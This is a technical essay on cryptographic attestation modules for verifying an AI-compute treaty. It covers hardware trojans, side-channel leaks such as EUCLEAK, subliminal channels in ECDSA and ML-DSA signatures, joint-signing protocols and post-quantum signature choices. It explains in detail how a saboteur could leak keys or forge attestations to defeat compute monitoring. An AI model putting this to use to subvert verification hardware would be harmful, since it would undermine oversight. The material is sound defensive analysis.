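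Leaks through refusal to answer are harder to prevent. Suppose a module returns an invalid signature whenever the next bit of its key is 1. If a checker blocks the invalid signatures, the verifier can still read the key from which attestations are missing. Ateniese and colleagues prove that no such checker can protect the key while still passing on valid signatures, unless it shuts down permanently after the first invalid one.

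A trojan that shuts the module down permanently can leak information only through the timing of the failure. A module that attests once a minute for five years has about 2.6 million opportunities to fail, so the timing can convey about 21 bits. That is too little to help someone search for a 256-bit key, but it is twice what the Soviets would have needed to identify a silo.

A treaty should therefore require the host to replace a module after any invalid signature, rather than restart it. Under this rule, a random fault would also take a module out of service. A dishonest host might deliberately cause faults to interrupt monitoring, so the treaty should also require inspection of the failed module and its accelerator.

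### A trojan in the power supply

The host supplies the module's electricity and can measure how much the module draws. Power use can reveal secrets, so some chip designers build their circuits from gates that use nearly the same energy whatever data they process. Becker and colleagues used their doping technique to undermine this protection in an AES circuit.

They altered only two gates. In their measurements of one type of gate, the original used 61 to 69 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) for all eight combinations of inputs. The altered version used 59 to 64 for six of them and about 120 for the other two, in which input *A* is 1 and input *B* is 0. The third input is a random bit meant to disguise the data, but the extra energy appears whether that bit is 0 or 1.

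The altered gates compute the same results as the originals, so the chip passes every functional test. An attacker who knows where the altered gates are can predict when they will use extra energy for each guess at part of the key, then see which guess best fits the measured power. The altered circuit still resisted many common power attacks, so a laboratory running the standard tests might well have approved it.

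Becker and colleagues attacked encryption, but a similar attack could work on signing. A gate in the signing engine that draws extra power when a certain nonce bit is 1 would give the host one bit of each nonce, and lattice reduction could then recover the key. Neither unique signatures nor a checker on the wire would prevent this leak. Inspectors could compare the power use of a suspect chip with that of a clean one, but if the trojan is in the factory's masks, there may be no clean chip. They could instead compare the suspect chip's power use with a simulation, or look for the altered doping under a microscope.

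### EUCLEAK

A flaw in Infineon's security chips shows how long a leak of this type can go unnoticed, even without a saboteur. To sign with ECDSA, a chip has to compute 1/*k* modulo *n*. Infineon's library used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which repeatedly divides one number by another and continues with the remainder. For the toy nonce, *k* = 5 and *n* = 23, the steps are:

- 23 = 4·5 + 3
- 5 = 1·3 + 2
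- 3 = 1·2 + 1
- 2 = 2·1 + 0

The quotients are 4, 1, 1 and 2. Anyone who knows them can work backwards from the last step: 4 + 1/(1 + 1/(1 + 1/2)) = 23/5, which reveals the nonce. Roche found that the time the chip took for each division depended on the numbers involved, and that a probe held over the chip could detect these differences in its electromagnetic emissions. The timings contained enough information to reconstruct the input, although they did not give every quotient directly.

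As a countermeasure, Infineon's chip multiplied *k* by a random mask before the inversion and removed the mask afterwards, so the emissions revealed only the product. But the mask had only 32 bits, so an attacker who has the product can try all 4.3 billion masks, compute a candidate key for each, and check it against the public key.

The attack requires a few minutes of access to the device and about €10,000 of equipment. The computation afterwards took Roche about 24 hours, and more engineering could reduce it to under an hour. Roche extracted keys from a smart card and a YubiKey, a popular login token, and found strong evidence that Infineon's Trusted Platform Modules have the same flaw. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of resistance to attack. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes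 a later attempt by the security company NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

For a treaty host, EUCLEAK would be far more useful than reading fuses with an ion beam, because it leaves the module able to respond to inspectors. At ten minutes per module, one team could record the emissions of 10,000 modules in about 70 days of continuous work.

The leak is simple to fix. Infineon made the mask as long as the nonce, and designers can also use an inversion method whose timing doesn't depend on its input. Roche's 2025 slides on *EUCLEAK* list corrected library versions for most of the affected chip families, but most chips already in use can't be updated. A treaty module whose signing code is in read-only memory couldn't be updated either.

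As with Infineon's weak RSA keys, nothing in Roche's account suggests sabotage, but a saboteur could choose a short mask deliberately, because it would look like an ordinary attempt to save time. Reviewers from both states should therefore ask for a written justification of every mask length and every operation whose duration depends on a secret. They should also make their own measurements of finished modules' emissions, using keys they know, instead of relying on a certificate.

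## Can rival states share key generation and signing?

Two states that cannot agree on who should make the module might still agree on a protocol in which each contributes its own input to the key and to every signature. Such protocols protect the key as long as one participant is honest, and each state can supply a participant it trusts. However, one of the states also controls the building that houses the hardware.

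### Random values that neither state controls

Suppose states A and B need a random value, for instance to choose which modules inspectors will take apart. They can generate it together:

1. A picks a random string *a* and a second random string *x*, and sends B the digest H(*a* ‖ *x*). B does the same with its own strings *b* and *y*.
2. Once both digests have arrived, each state reveals its strings.
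3. Each state checks the other's strings against the digest and computes *s* = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The digest is called a commitment because a state that has sent it cannot then change its strings. The second string keeps the first one hidden. If *a* were a single coin flip and A sent only H(*a*), B could hash 0 and 1 and see which matched.

Each state has to fix its string before it sees the other's, so *s* is unpredictable as long as either state chooses its string at random, even if the other always submits all zeros.

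The one loophole is that the state that reveals last learns the result first, and can refuse to reveal if it dislikes that result. If the rules then allow one more attempt, a state that wants heads gets it three times out of four. An agreement should therefore count a refusal against the state that refuses.

Nobody can predict *s* in advance, so it works for choosing modules or as a challenge. It would be useless as a private key, because both states know it afterwards and either could sign with it. The states could instead send *a* and *b* to the module privately, but then they couldn't tell whether the module had used them.

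### A key that only the module holds

True2F, the design for login tokens by Dauterman and colleagues, solves this problem with elliptic-curve arithmetic. In their setting the token is the module, and the user's browser is a partner that checks its behaviour. They generate the key as follows:

1. The partner picks a random number *v* and sends the module a commitment to it.
2. The module picks its own random number *u* and replies with the point *U* = *uG*.
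3. The partner reveals *v* and computes the public key, *Q* = *U* + *vG*.
4. The module checks the commitment and computes the private key, *d* = *u* + *v* mod *n*.

With the toy value *n* = 23, if *u* = 21 and *v* = 9, then *d* = (21 + 9) mod 23 = 7. The partner knows *v* and the point *uG*, but on a real curve it could not feasibly recover *u* from that point.

A trojan has to fix *U* before it sees *v*, so it can't steer *Q* towards a key its maker already knows. A maker who can predict *u*, perhaps through a rigged noise circuit, still doesn't know *v*. Unlike ordinary re-keying, this procedure also lets the partner detect a module that discards *v*, because the partner has computed *Q* itself and signatures will verify under *Q* only if the module signs with *u* + *v*.

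The protection fails if *v* leaks, because someone who gets *u* from the maker and intercepts *v* on the cable only has to add them. The partner should send *v* over a short, shielded connection and erase it afterwards.

Two states could both act as partners, making the key *d* = *u* + *v*_A + *v*_B. Each would show the other its point, *v*_A*G* or *v*_B*G*, so that both could compute *Q*. They would have to commit to these points before showing them, or the second state could choose its point to cancel the first. The maker and one state together would still lack the other state's number.

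Modules such as Caliptra derive further keys from the first, and a trojan could cheat at that stage. True2F also guards against this. The module uses a second secret to compute, for any label, a number *y* and a proof that *y* is the only correct number for that label. The derived private key is *dy* and the derived public key is *yQ*, so the partner can check the proof and compute the public key itself. An attestation module could use this to change keys after a firmware update without another ceremony. However, the partner knows *y*, and anyone who has both *y* and a derived private key can divide the key by *y* to get *d*, so derived private keys would also have to stay in the core.

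### Signatures with a shared nonce

A malicious signer can leak its key through its choice of nonce, so True2F takes that choice away. It relies on the fact that a nonce, like a private key, is a random number with a matching point:

1. The module and the partner run the key generation protocol again. The module ends up with a nonce *k*, and the partner with the point *K* = *kG*.
2. The module signs the message using *k* and gives the partner the signature (*r*, *s*).
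3. The partner checks the signature and recovers the nonce's point from it, as any verifier can. The result must be *K* or −*K*.
4. If (*r*, *s*) is valid, so is (*r*, *n* − *s*). The partner forwards one of the two at random.

The last step looks fussy, but without it the module could leak one bit per signature by choosing between the two versions.

The protocol produces an ordinary ECDSA signature, so the verifier's software doesn't change. Dauterman and colleagues ran it on a login token that Google's employees use, which has a 24 MHz processor, without changing the hardware. An authentication took 57 milliseconds on the token, compared with 23 without the protection. Most of the extra time goes into multiplying elliptic-curve points, because the module and the partner do two multiplications each, while plain ECDSA needs one in total. The delay would hardly matter for a module that signs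 once a minute.

The guarantee does not cover timing channels, hidden radios, or anyone who can reach the module without going through the partner. Such a person could send a secret input that triggers a trojan that reveals everything, which is a serious gap when the module is in a rival's building.

### Firewalls that face inwards

True2F is a special case of a broader idea. An ordinary firewall protects a computer from the network, while the reverse firewall that Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz, in *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls*, define protects a user from the user's own computer. It sits between the computer and the outside world and may alter messages in both directions. They require three things of it:

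- If the computer works properly, the firewall must not break the protocol.
- If the protocol is secure with an honest computer, it must stay secure with the firewall in place, whatever the computer does.
- The computer must not be able to leak anything through it.

The firewall has no access to the computer's secrets, and the protocol should be secure without it when the computer is honest. Users can chain several firewalls, and one correct firewall in the chain is enough. This is attractive for a treaty because each state could add its own firewall without inspecting the other's. But True2F's partner knows its own random contributions, so it needs more care than a firewall that only sees messages.

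Security chips in ordinary PCs raise a similar problem. Since 2004, the standard for Trusted Platform Modules has included direct anonymous attestation, which lets a computer prove that it contains a genuine module without revealing which one. Anonymity originally depended on the module following the protocol. A malicious module could hide an identifier, or its secret key, in the random values used in its signatures, and its maker could then track the computer or forge statements in its name.

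Cryptographers later redesigned the protocol so that the module and the surrounding computer each hold part of the key and sign together. The computer adds its own randomness to the module's output and does most of the computation, and the designers estimated that signing would take under 40 milliseconds. Nobody can forge an attestation if either the module or the computer is honest, and the computer's owner stays anonymous even if the module is malicious.

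The redesign assumes that a malicious module can reach its maker only through an honest computer. This assumption fits the case where the host fears that the maker is allied with the verifier. The redesign doesn't help a verifier who fears the host, because the host owns the computer and could combine its part of the key with whatever a friendly maker supplies.

### Splitting the key among suppliers

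In True2F, one chip still ends up with the whole key. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, 2017) presents Myst, a system that never assembles the whole key. Each chip *i* in a group picks a secret share *x*ᵢ and computes the point *X*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ*G*. The chips exchange digests of their points, then the points themselves, and check each point against its digest. The group's public key is the sum of the points, and the private key is the sum of the shares, which no chip ever computes. Exchanging digests first matters here too, because a dishonest chip that saw the other points before committing to its own could choose it so that the total was a public key whose private key it knew.

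To sign jointly, Myst uses Schnorr signatures, a relative of ECDSA with a simpler equation. The signer picks a nonce *k*, computes *R* = *kG*, hashes *R* with the message to get a number *e*, and outputs

*s* = *k* − *e*·*d* mod *n*

A signer computes *s* = *k* − *ed*, and the verifier checks that *sG* + *eQ* equals *R*. Computing *s* takes only a subtraction and a multiplication by the public number *e*, so each chip can do it with its own shares of *d* and *k*, and somebody can add the results to get *s*. For example, working modulo *n* = 23, suppose three chips hold key shares 4, 11 and 15, which add up to *d* = 7, and nonces 2, 8 and 18, which add up to *k* = 5. If *e* = 6, the chips output 1, 11 and 20. These add up to 9, which is what a single signer would get from 5 − 6·7.

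ECDSA divides by the nonce, and a division doesn't split into a sum this way. CRoCS (2025) accordingly lists RSA and Schnorr as the easy schemes to split. Split RSA keys are already in wide use in Smart-ID, which relies on a remote server to make up for the phone's weak protection. *Universally Composable Server-Supported Signatures for Smartphones* (Snetkov, Vakarjuk and Laud) describes Smart-ID as available in five European countries. CRoCS put the number of users at four million.

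Mavroudis and colleagues built a circuit board with 120 smart-card chips in 40 groups of three, each group containing chips from three different manufacturers. A signature took about 517 milliseconds regardless of group size, because the chips work in parallel. Generating a key took 303 milliseconds longer with three chips than with one. Each chip signs the messages it sends, so even a hostile controller passing them between chips can drop messages but not forge them.

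The proof that nobody can forge a signature covers only a constant number of signing requests, and its bound gets much weaker with each request. A treaty module would sign millions of times, so it would need a joint signing protocol with a stronger proof.

### When the chips fail together

Mavroudis and colleagues estimate the benefit of splitting with a simple formula. If each chip has probability *p* of being compromised, and the chips are independent, a group of *k* chips keeps the key safe with probability

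1 − *p*^*k*

For *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 3, that is 1 − 0.001 = 99.9%, compared with 90% for one chip. Each extra chip cuts the risk by a factor of ten.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a single cause could compromise every chip at once. If this happens with probability *c*, the probability of failure becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*k*. With *c* = 0.01, a group of three fails with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the estimate under independence.

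| Chips in the group | Risk if independent | Risk with a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |

Beyond three chips, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, and more chips won't reduce it.

Myst's chips could fail together for several reasons. They all run the same program, which a trusted developer writes and signs, and they use the same curve. If a single company designed all the chips, splitting the key among them would protect only against tampering in the factories. Dufka, Sedlacek and Svenda point out in *SHINE* that a flaw in the protocol can expose the key even when the devices and implementations differ. Two states could each write software for their own chip from a common specification. The main shared weakness would then be the specification, which is much shorter to review than the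 software.

The formula is also slightly unsuited to a treaty, because a state should assume that its rival's chip is hostile rather than give that a probability such as 10%. Its safety then depends entirely on its own chip. Two chips, one from each state, are enough for this purpose, and a third from elsewhere helps only if a state worries that someone has infiltrated its own factory.

### Voting compared with splitting

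Petrie and Aarne suggest another way to use several suppliers in flexHEG. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers would run the same instructions, compare their outputs and settle disagreements by majority vote. This catches a processor that gives a wrong answer. But if the instructions include signing with a common key, each processor needs a copy of that key, and a leak from any one of them would let someone forge attestations outside the device, where the majority vote doesn't apply.

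The table assumes that each of three chips is compromised with probability 0.1, independently, and that the people behind compromised chips cooperate.

| Arrangement | Risk that someone can forge | Risk that someone can block signing |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 10% | 10% |
| Three chips with the same key, majority vote | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| Key split three ways, all must sign | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Key split so that any two can sign | 2.8% | 2.8% |

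With a copied key, extra chips make forgery more likely. If each of three chips has an independent 10% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. Splitting the key reverses the two columns. Each chip can also work out the answer separately and sign with its share only if its answer matches the statement, which gives most of the benefit of voting without copying the key.

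The states could avoid a joint protocol by having each chip sign every attestation with its own key, much as in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*. But the verifier's chip would then write a whole signature by itself and could hide data in it. In a joint Schnorr signature, if the verifier's chip has to commit to its point before it sees the one from the host's chip, the host's random contribution removes any hidden message. Myst skips this commitment when signing because it collects the points in advance for speed. The extra exchange would be practical once a minute. The hidden channel would also disappear if each chip signed separately with a unique signature scheme, which allows only one valid signature per key and message.

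### Who plays the honest partner?

In arms control, "certification" is the host's work to make sure that equipment won't reveal the host's secrets, and "authentication" is the verifier's work to make sure that the data are true (Brotz, *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*). According to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the host requires total confidence and the verifier "appropriate" confidence, though either side has a veto.

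A True2F-style partner suits the host because the host can build it, put it on the wire outside the module and let nobody else touch it. Even if the module's maker is allied with the verifier and knows *u*, the host keeps *v*, so the verifier can't compute the key or read anything hidden in the signatures.

The same arrangement does not protect the verifier if the maker is allied with the host, because the host knows *v*, the maker supplies *u*, and together they have the key. The verifier therefore needs a partner of its own, and there are two places to put it.

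The verifier could keep its computer at home and connect to the module over the network. The distance isn't a problem, since a few extra round trips take well under two seconds. But the verifier's *v* has to travel through the host's cables, and encrypting it doesn't help if the maker also knows the module's decryption key. The verifier could instead hold a share of a split key at home without ever sending it. Nobody could then sign without the verifier, but its computer would be signing whatever measurement arrived from the host's building, unable to check whether it was true.

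The second option is to put the verifier's chip inside the sealed enclosure, beside the accelerator, where it can read the measurement directly and withhold its share if the statement is false. The host would put its own chip, holding the other share, next to it so that the verifier can't fabricate evidence of a violation. Each state would then have to trust only its own chip to keep a share secret.

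This creates risks for both sides. The host has to accept a rival's chip within reach of its accelerator, and that chip could leak any data it receives. The host should therefore give it only the data it needs to check the statement, and connect its output only to the host's own chip. The verifier has to leave its chip in the host's hands for years. The host already has its own share, so it needs to extract only the verifier's. For a host with an ion-beam laboratory, defeating the two chips is no harder than defeating one chip that the verifier built alone. The *p*^*k* formula doesn't apply because one of the chips belongs to the attacker.

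The verifier also has to deliver the chip safely. Brotz argues that equipment counts as coming from whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it off the shelf. By that standard, the verifier's chip would count as the host's if it were left unsupervised in the host's warehouse overnight. Both states would have to be present from the chip's arrival until they seal the enclosure.

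### When one side's chip refuses

If both chips must sign, either can stop the attestations. The host might do this to hide a training run. The verifier might do it to make the host look guilty, or to halt the accelerators if they need regular attestations to keep working. Petrie and Aarne note the same risk of sabotage by one bad processor.

Mavroudis and colleagues explain that a dishonest supplier can block even spare groups of chips, because it has a chip in every group. They accept this because a chip that blocks its group is easier to notice and replace than one that leaks secrets. Letting any two of three chips sign would remove each state's veto, but the third chip would have to come from a country that both states trust, since that country could join with either state to forge attestations.

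Spare chips do help with accidental failures. Suppose 2% of chips fail each year. With one chip from each state, about 4% of modules stop signing, or 396 out of 10,000. If each state installs two chips with the same key share, and either one is enough, a module stops only when both chips from one state have failed, which happens to about 8 in 10,000. Stoppages would then be rare enough for inspectors to investigate each one.

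The states may still not find out who caused a stoppage. If a message between the chips goes missing, the sender may have withheld it, the receiver may be lying, or something on the wire may have dropped it. True2F has the same problem. The partner can detect a faulty module but cannot prove the fault to a third party, and the paper leaves that to future work. An agreement should therefore attach consequences to any stoppage, such as a deadline for admitting inspectors, that apply without first settling whose chip caused it.

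The number of times the module can abort and retry a signature should also be limited. In True2F, the module has the complete nonce before it signs, so a trojan could abort until the nonce's first eight bits were zero, which takes 256 attempts on average. After 32 or more such signatures, whoever planted the trojan could recover the key by lattice reduction, even if the partner had followed every step. The attack requires thousands of aborted attempts, so it would be easy to notice if someone counted them.

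### What the protocol adds to the core

Sharing key generation and signing adds fairly little to the module. True2F increased the token's code from 64 to 75 kilobytes, including a login counter that an attestation module wouldn't need. The protocol itself took about 1,400 lines of new or changed C code, and it reuses the hash and point multiplication that ECDSA already requires. The module also needs a source of fresh randomness for each signature, which Caliptra avoids by deriving its nonces. A predictable source is harmless, though, as long as the partner's contribution stays secret.

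The partner is a bigger addition because it is a second cryptographic device with its own random number generator and point multiplication. Splitting the key therefore requires two complete signing cores instead of one, which roughly doubles the total circuitry. But each state designs its own half and doesn't have to persuade the other that its half keeps secrets well. The rival needs to know only what the chip can access and what it can send.

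Protocol code can also introduce leaks. *JCFROST*, an implementation of a newer joint Schnorr protocol for smart cards, warns that an attacker who can time its operations precisely may be able to compromise it, because its arithmetic library doesn't run in constant time. A host has ample time to make such measurements. Heavier protocols are also difficult to run on small chips, and *Two-Party ECDSA with JavaCard-Based Smartcards* describes limited computing power as a significant obstacle to splitting an ECDSA key between a card and a phone. True2F and Myst both rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer would break. Joint signing is harder with the lattice-based schemes meant to replace it.

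Splitting the key or adding a second signer doesn't make the measurements more reliable, because two chips that read the same rigged counter will both sign the wrong number. Each state could attach its own counter to the accelerator, but the counter would need access to internal signals that come from the accelerator's maker.

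## Which post-quantum signature schemes suit an attestation module?

Anyone with a large enough quantum computer could compute a module's ECDSA private key from its public key alone, which the verifier must have, and then forge attestations without touching the module. A module that stays in service into the 2030s therefore needs a signature scheme that resists quantum attacks. Several exist, but some suit a distrusted chip much better than others.

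### What a quantum computer would do to ECDSA

Ordinary computers have no efficient way to get an ECDSA private key *d* from the public key *Q* = *dG*. Shor's algorithm gives a quantum computer one:

1. The machine prepares a combination of all pairs of numbers (*a*, *b*) and computes *aG* + *bQ* for all of them at once.
2. Because *Q* = *dG*, this equals (*a* + *bd*)*G*. Pairs with the same *a* + *bd* give the same point, which creates a regular pattern that depends on *d*.
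3. A quantum Fourier transform picks out the pattern, and a measurement yields two numbers *u* and *v* with *v* = *u*·*d* mod *n*.
4. An ordinary computer calculates *d* = *v*/*u* mod *n*.

For the toy key with *n* = 23 and *d* = 7, the machine might return *u* = 5 and *v* = 12. Then 12/5 is 7 modulo 23, because 5·7 = 35 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 23. Recovering the key from this output is easy compared with building the machine. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for P-256, a common 256-bit curve, in which the final recovery takes seven arithmetic operations.

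Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography have fallen fast. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that a machine with under 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit curve in minutes. That is nearly 20 times fewer qubits than previously estimated. They withheld their circuits and published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist.

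Other designs need fewer qubits but more time. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates at most 30,000 qubits and one hour, but assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never happens. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) estimates a few days with 26,000 qubits, and the company IonQ estimates under 26 days with 20,000. Experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms of the kind the atomic design uses, but have computed with only hundreds.

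Nobody knows when a quantum computer able to break elliptic-curve signatures will exist, and a state that built one would have good reason to hide it. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) rules out larger elliptic-curve keys as a remedy.

### How long the signatures have to last

An attestation that the verifier checked in 2029 remains good evidence in 2036, even if anyone can forge that module's signature by then, because nobody could in 2029. Encryption is different, because a spy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer exists.

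This holds only if the states can prove when they recorded it. Someone who computes the key in 2036 can also sign a false attestation containing a challenge from 2029. To prevent backdating, both states could keep a running digest of all attestations and sign each other's copy at intervals with a quantum-resistant scheme. Cryptographers expect hash functions with long enough outputs to withstand quantum computers.

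Once an attacker breaks the key, they can forge signatures freely, while the real module still gives inspectors the right answers. The host could use forged signatures to hide violations, or the verifier could use them to invent violations. Even a rumour of a working quantum computer would help a guilty host disown its signatures. Changing the attestation key every week might defeat a quantum computer that needs 26 days to break each key, but the attacker could target the long-lived identity key that certifies the attestation keys.

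The states can't replace a signing circuit after manufacture. If they settle a design in 2027, install modules from 2029 to 2031 and run each for five years, the last ones will still be signing in 2036. Firmware checks are even more urgent, since NSA notes that designers often can't update the code that verifies firmware, so the choice of scheme lasts as long as the system. A host that could forge a firmware signature could load code that sends the core false measurements to sign.

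American deadlines fall within the same period. From 1 January 2027, new equipment for US national security systems must comply with NSA's algorithm list, CNSA 2.0, unless NSA makes an exception. Equipment that can't support the listed algorithms must be phased out by the end of 2030, and using those algorithms becomes mandatory by the end of 2031. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets the same 2031 date for signatures in other important federal systems. From January 2028, the US programme that evaluates commercial security products will refuse new products that don't fully comply with CNSA 2.0, according to atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*.

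A treaty need not follow any of this, but American chipmakers will build what their government buys. For general signing, that is ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA. A rival state that remembers Dual EC may trust the scheme less because NSA recommends it.

### The candidates

ML-DSA and FN-DSA (better known as Falcon) rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions. NIST has approved all of them except FN-DSA, which is still a draft.

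| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | What an attacker would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA, 256-bit curve | 64 | 64 | Compute *d* from *dG* |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | Solve equations with small unknown errors |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | The same, in more dimensions |
| FN-DSA-1024 (draft) | 1,793 | 1,280 | Find short vectors in an NTRU lattice |
| SLH-DSA-256s | 64 | 29,792 | Break the hash function |
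| LMS, 192-bit hashes, 2²⁰ signatures | 48 | 1,740 | Break the hash function |
| XMSS, 192-bit hashes, 2²⁰ signatures | 52 | 1,732 | Break the hash function |

The ML-DSA sizes come from Open Quantum Safe's *ML-DSA*, which lists those of the final standard, FIPS 204. Some Caliptra slides still show the sizes of Dilithium, the earlier draft. Signature size hardly matters for a module that signs once a minute, since a year of ML-DSA-87 signatures takes up 2.4 gigabytes.

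### ML-DSA

The private key contains two lists of small numbers, *s*₁ and *s*₂. The public key is a table of numbers *A* and the result *t* = *A*·*s*₁ + *s*₂, modulo a fixed prime. Without *s*₂, anyone could find *s*₁ by ordinary algebra. The small errors that *s*₂ adds make the problem hard, as far as anyone knows even for a quantum computer. The module signs as follows:

1. It picks a list *y* of random numbers, much larger than those in *s*₁, and computes *w* = *A*·*y*.
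2. It hashes the message together with the leading digits of *w* to get *c*, a list that is mostly zeros with a few entries of +1 or −1.
3. It computes *z* = *y* + *c*·*s*₁.
4. If any number in *z* is too large, or a similar check on *w* − *c*·*s*₂ fails, it starts again with a new *y*. Otherwise it outputs *c*, *z* and a short hint.

The verifier computes *A*·*z* − *c*·*t*, which equals *w* − *c*·*s*₂. Since *c*·*s*₂ is small, the verifier can use the hint to recover the leading digits of *w*. It then checks that hashing these digits with the message gives *c*.

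Step 4 keeps *z* from revealing the key. Suppose a number in *y* lies between −10 and 10, and the matching number in *c*·*s*₁ lies between −2 and 2. Publishing *z* = 12 would reveal that *c*·*s*₁ is 2. If the module publishes only values from −8 to 8, all of them are equally likely regardless of the value of *c*·*s*₁. ML-DSA-87 needs about four attempts per signature on average.

#### A second secret nonce

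The list *y* does the same job as the signing nonce in ECDSA, and exposing it is just as dangerous. Anyone who knows *y* can subtract it from *z* to get *c*·*s*₁, then solve for *s*₁. A trojan that computes *y* from the message and a secret constant therefore lets its maker recover the key from one signature.

Partial knowledge of *y* is also enough to recover the key. In *One Bit to Rule Them All*, Damm, Kraus and colleagues (2025) point out that *z* doesn't wrap around modulo the prime, so each leaked bit of *y* gives an approximate equation for the key. With enough of these equations, linear regression, which fits a line to noisy data, can find the key. For ML-DSA-65 this may take up to 2.4 million useful equations, but in *Descent into Broken Trust*, Schubert, Paskarbeit and colleagues (2026) developed an attack that needs far fewer.

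ML-DSA can sign without a random number generator. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) distinguishes "hedged" signing, which mixes fresh random bits into *y*, from deterministic signing, which derives *y* from a stored secret and the message alone. Once the key exists, a weak generator does little harm in either mode because the stored secret still protects *y*. As with deterministic ECDSA, nobody outside the chip can check that it derives *y* deterministically.

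#### Hidden messages and weakened checks

A receiver who knows *s*₁ can recover *y* from any ML-DSA signature, so a trojan can use *y* to carry encrypted data. *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding* (Idrassi, 2026) describes a kilobyte-sized channel in each signature, compared with 32 bytes in ECDSA. At one signature a minute and one kilobyte per signature, each module could leak about 500 megabytes a year, compared with 17 megabytes using ECDSA.

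A saboteur could also change one constant, lowering the safety margin in step 4 from 375 to 0, so that signatures reveal information about *s*₁ and *s*₂. *Fuzzing+Hardware Performance Counters-Based Detection of Algorithm Subversion Attacks on Post-Quantum Signature Schemes* (2022) covers this attack on Dilithium. The verifier already repeats the check on *z*, so it would reject some of these signatures. It can't repeat the check on *w* − *c*·*s*₂, because the standard public key omits the last digits of *t* to save space. Those digits don't need to be secret, so the states could have each module export *t* in full. A checker on the wire could then compute *A*·*z* − *c*·*t* exactly and repeat both checks.

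The restarts are harder to check. An honest ML-DSA module discards about three attempts in four, so a trojan could discard extra attempts until the signature encoded a bit of the key. Many aborted attempts would look suspicious in True2F, the joint ECDSA protocol, but with ML-DSA, inspectors would have to notice that the average number of attempts was too high.

### FN-DSA

FN-DSA has the smallest signatures of the lattice schemes. Its private key is a set of short vectors that describe a lattice, and its public key describes the same lattice in a way that makes nearby points hard to find.

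1. The module hashes the message with a random 40-byte salt to get a target point.
2. Using the short vectors, it chooses a lattice point close to the target.
3. It outputs the salt and a compressed form of the gap between the two points. The verifier checks that the gap is short and leads to a lattice point.

The choice in step 2 has to be random, with exactly the right probabilities. If the module always chose the point easiest to reach with its short vectors, the gaps would gradually reveal the private key. Getting the probabilities right takes thousands of random values per signature and, in the usual implementations, floating-point arithmetic. NSA prefers ML-DSA because FN-DSA seems more prone to implementation errors, and it does not expect to add FN-DSA to CNSA 2.0. In a distrusted chip, a saboteur could disguise a deliberate bias as a rounding error, so FN-DSA seems the worst choice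 here despite its small size.

### LMS and XMSS

Hash-based signatures start from a key that can sign only once. To sign a single digit *d* from 0 to 15, the module picks two random values, hashes each 15 times, and publishes the results. The signature is the first value hashed *d* times and the second hashed 15 − *d* times. The verifier finishes the hashing and compares the results with the published ones. A forger could hash the first value again to turn a 3 into a 4, but would need to undo a hash on the second. Real keys cover a whole digest, with 51 of these hash chains in the LMS version in the table.

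LMS combines many one-time keys into one public key. The module hashes them together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. That value is the main part of the public key. Each signature includes the number of the one-time key it used and the hashes that link that key to the final value. XMSS works in largely the same way.

#### A counter that nobody can turn back

Signing twice with the same one-time key can let a forger sign new messages. If the toy key signs both 3 and 9, the forger has the first value hashed three times and the second hashed six times, and can sign any digit from 3 to 9. The module must therefore keep a record of used keys that survives a power cut. NSA advises keeping this record in hardware.

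A host could attack the record directly by cutting the power just after a signature comes out, before the module has saved the new count, or by restoring an old copy of the memory that holds the count. The module should save the count, read it back and only then release the signature. Fuses are a good place for the count because a burned fuse is hard to restore, but at one fuse per signature, a module that signs once a minute for five years would need 2.6 million of them.

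The module can use fewer fuses by reserving keys in blocks. It burns one fuse to claim the next 1,024 keys, then counts within the block in ordinary memory. After a restart, it discards the rest of the block. With one restart a day and 1,440 daily signatures, the module would use two blocks a day, or about 3,650 fuses over five years.

A module that uses LMS or XMSS can also run out of keys. At one signature a minute, a tree of 2²⁰ keys lasts only two years. The next standard size, 2²⁵, lasts 64 years, but the module has to compute every key before it can produce the public key. That takes about 26 billion hashes, or seven hours at a million hashes per second. Versions with several layers of trees avoid this delay, but NSA excludes them from CNSA 2.0. NSA also approves LMS and XMSS only for signing software and firmware, so an attestation module that relied on them alone would not comply.

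#### Almost no room for hidden messages

In return, LMS comes close to having one valid signature per message. RSA and BLS have this property, but a quantum computer would break both. An LMS public key fixes nearly every value in every future signature, so the module can choose only the key number and a random salt of 24 or 32 bytes.

The states could also remove those choices by requiring the module to use its keys in order and to take the salt from a challenge to which both states contribute. The host's checker on the wire would then block any signature with the wrong key number or salt. A predictable salt gives up some protection against hash collisions, so the states should use the 256-bit version, although its signatures are somewhat larger.

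The verifier can also use the key numbers to count signatures. If it receives signatures 5,000 and 5,002 but not 5,001, the module may have signed something that the host never passed on.

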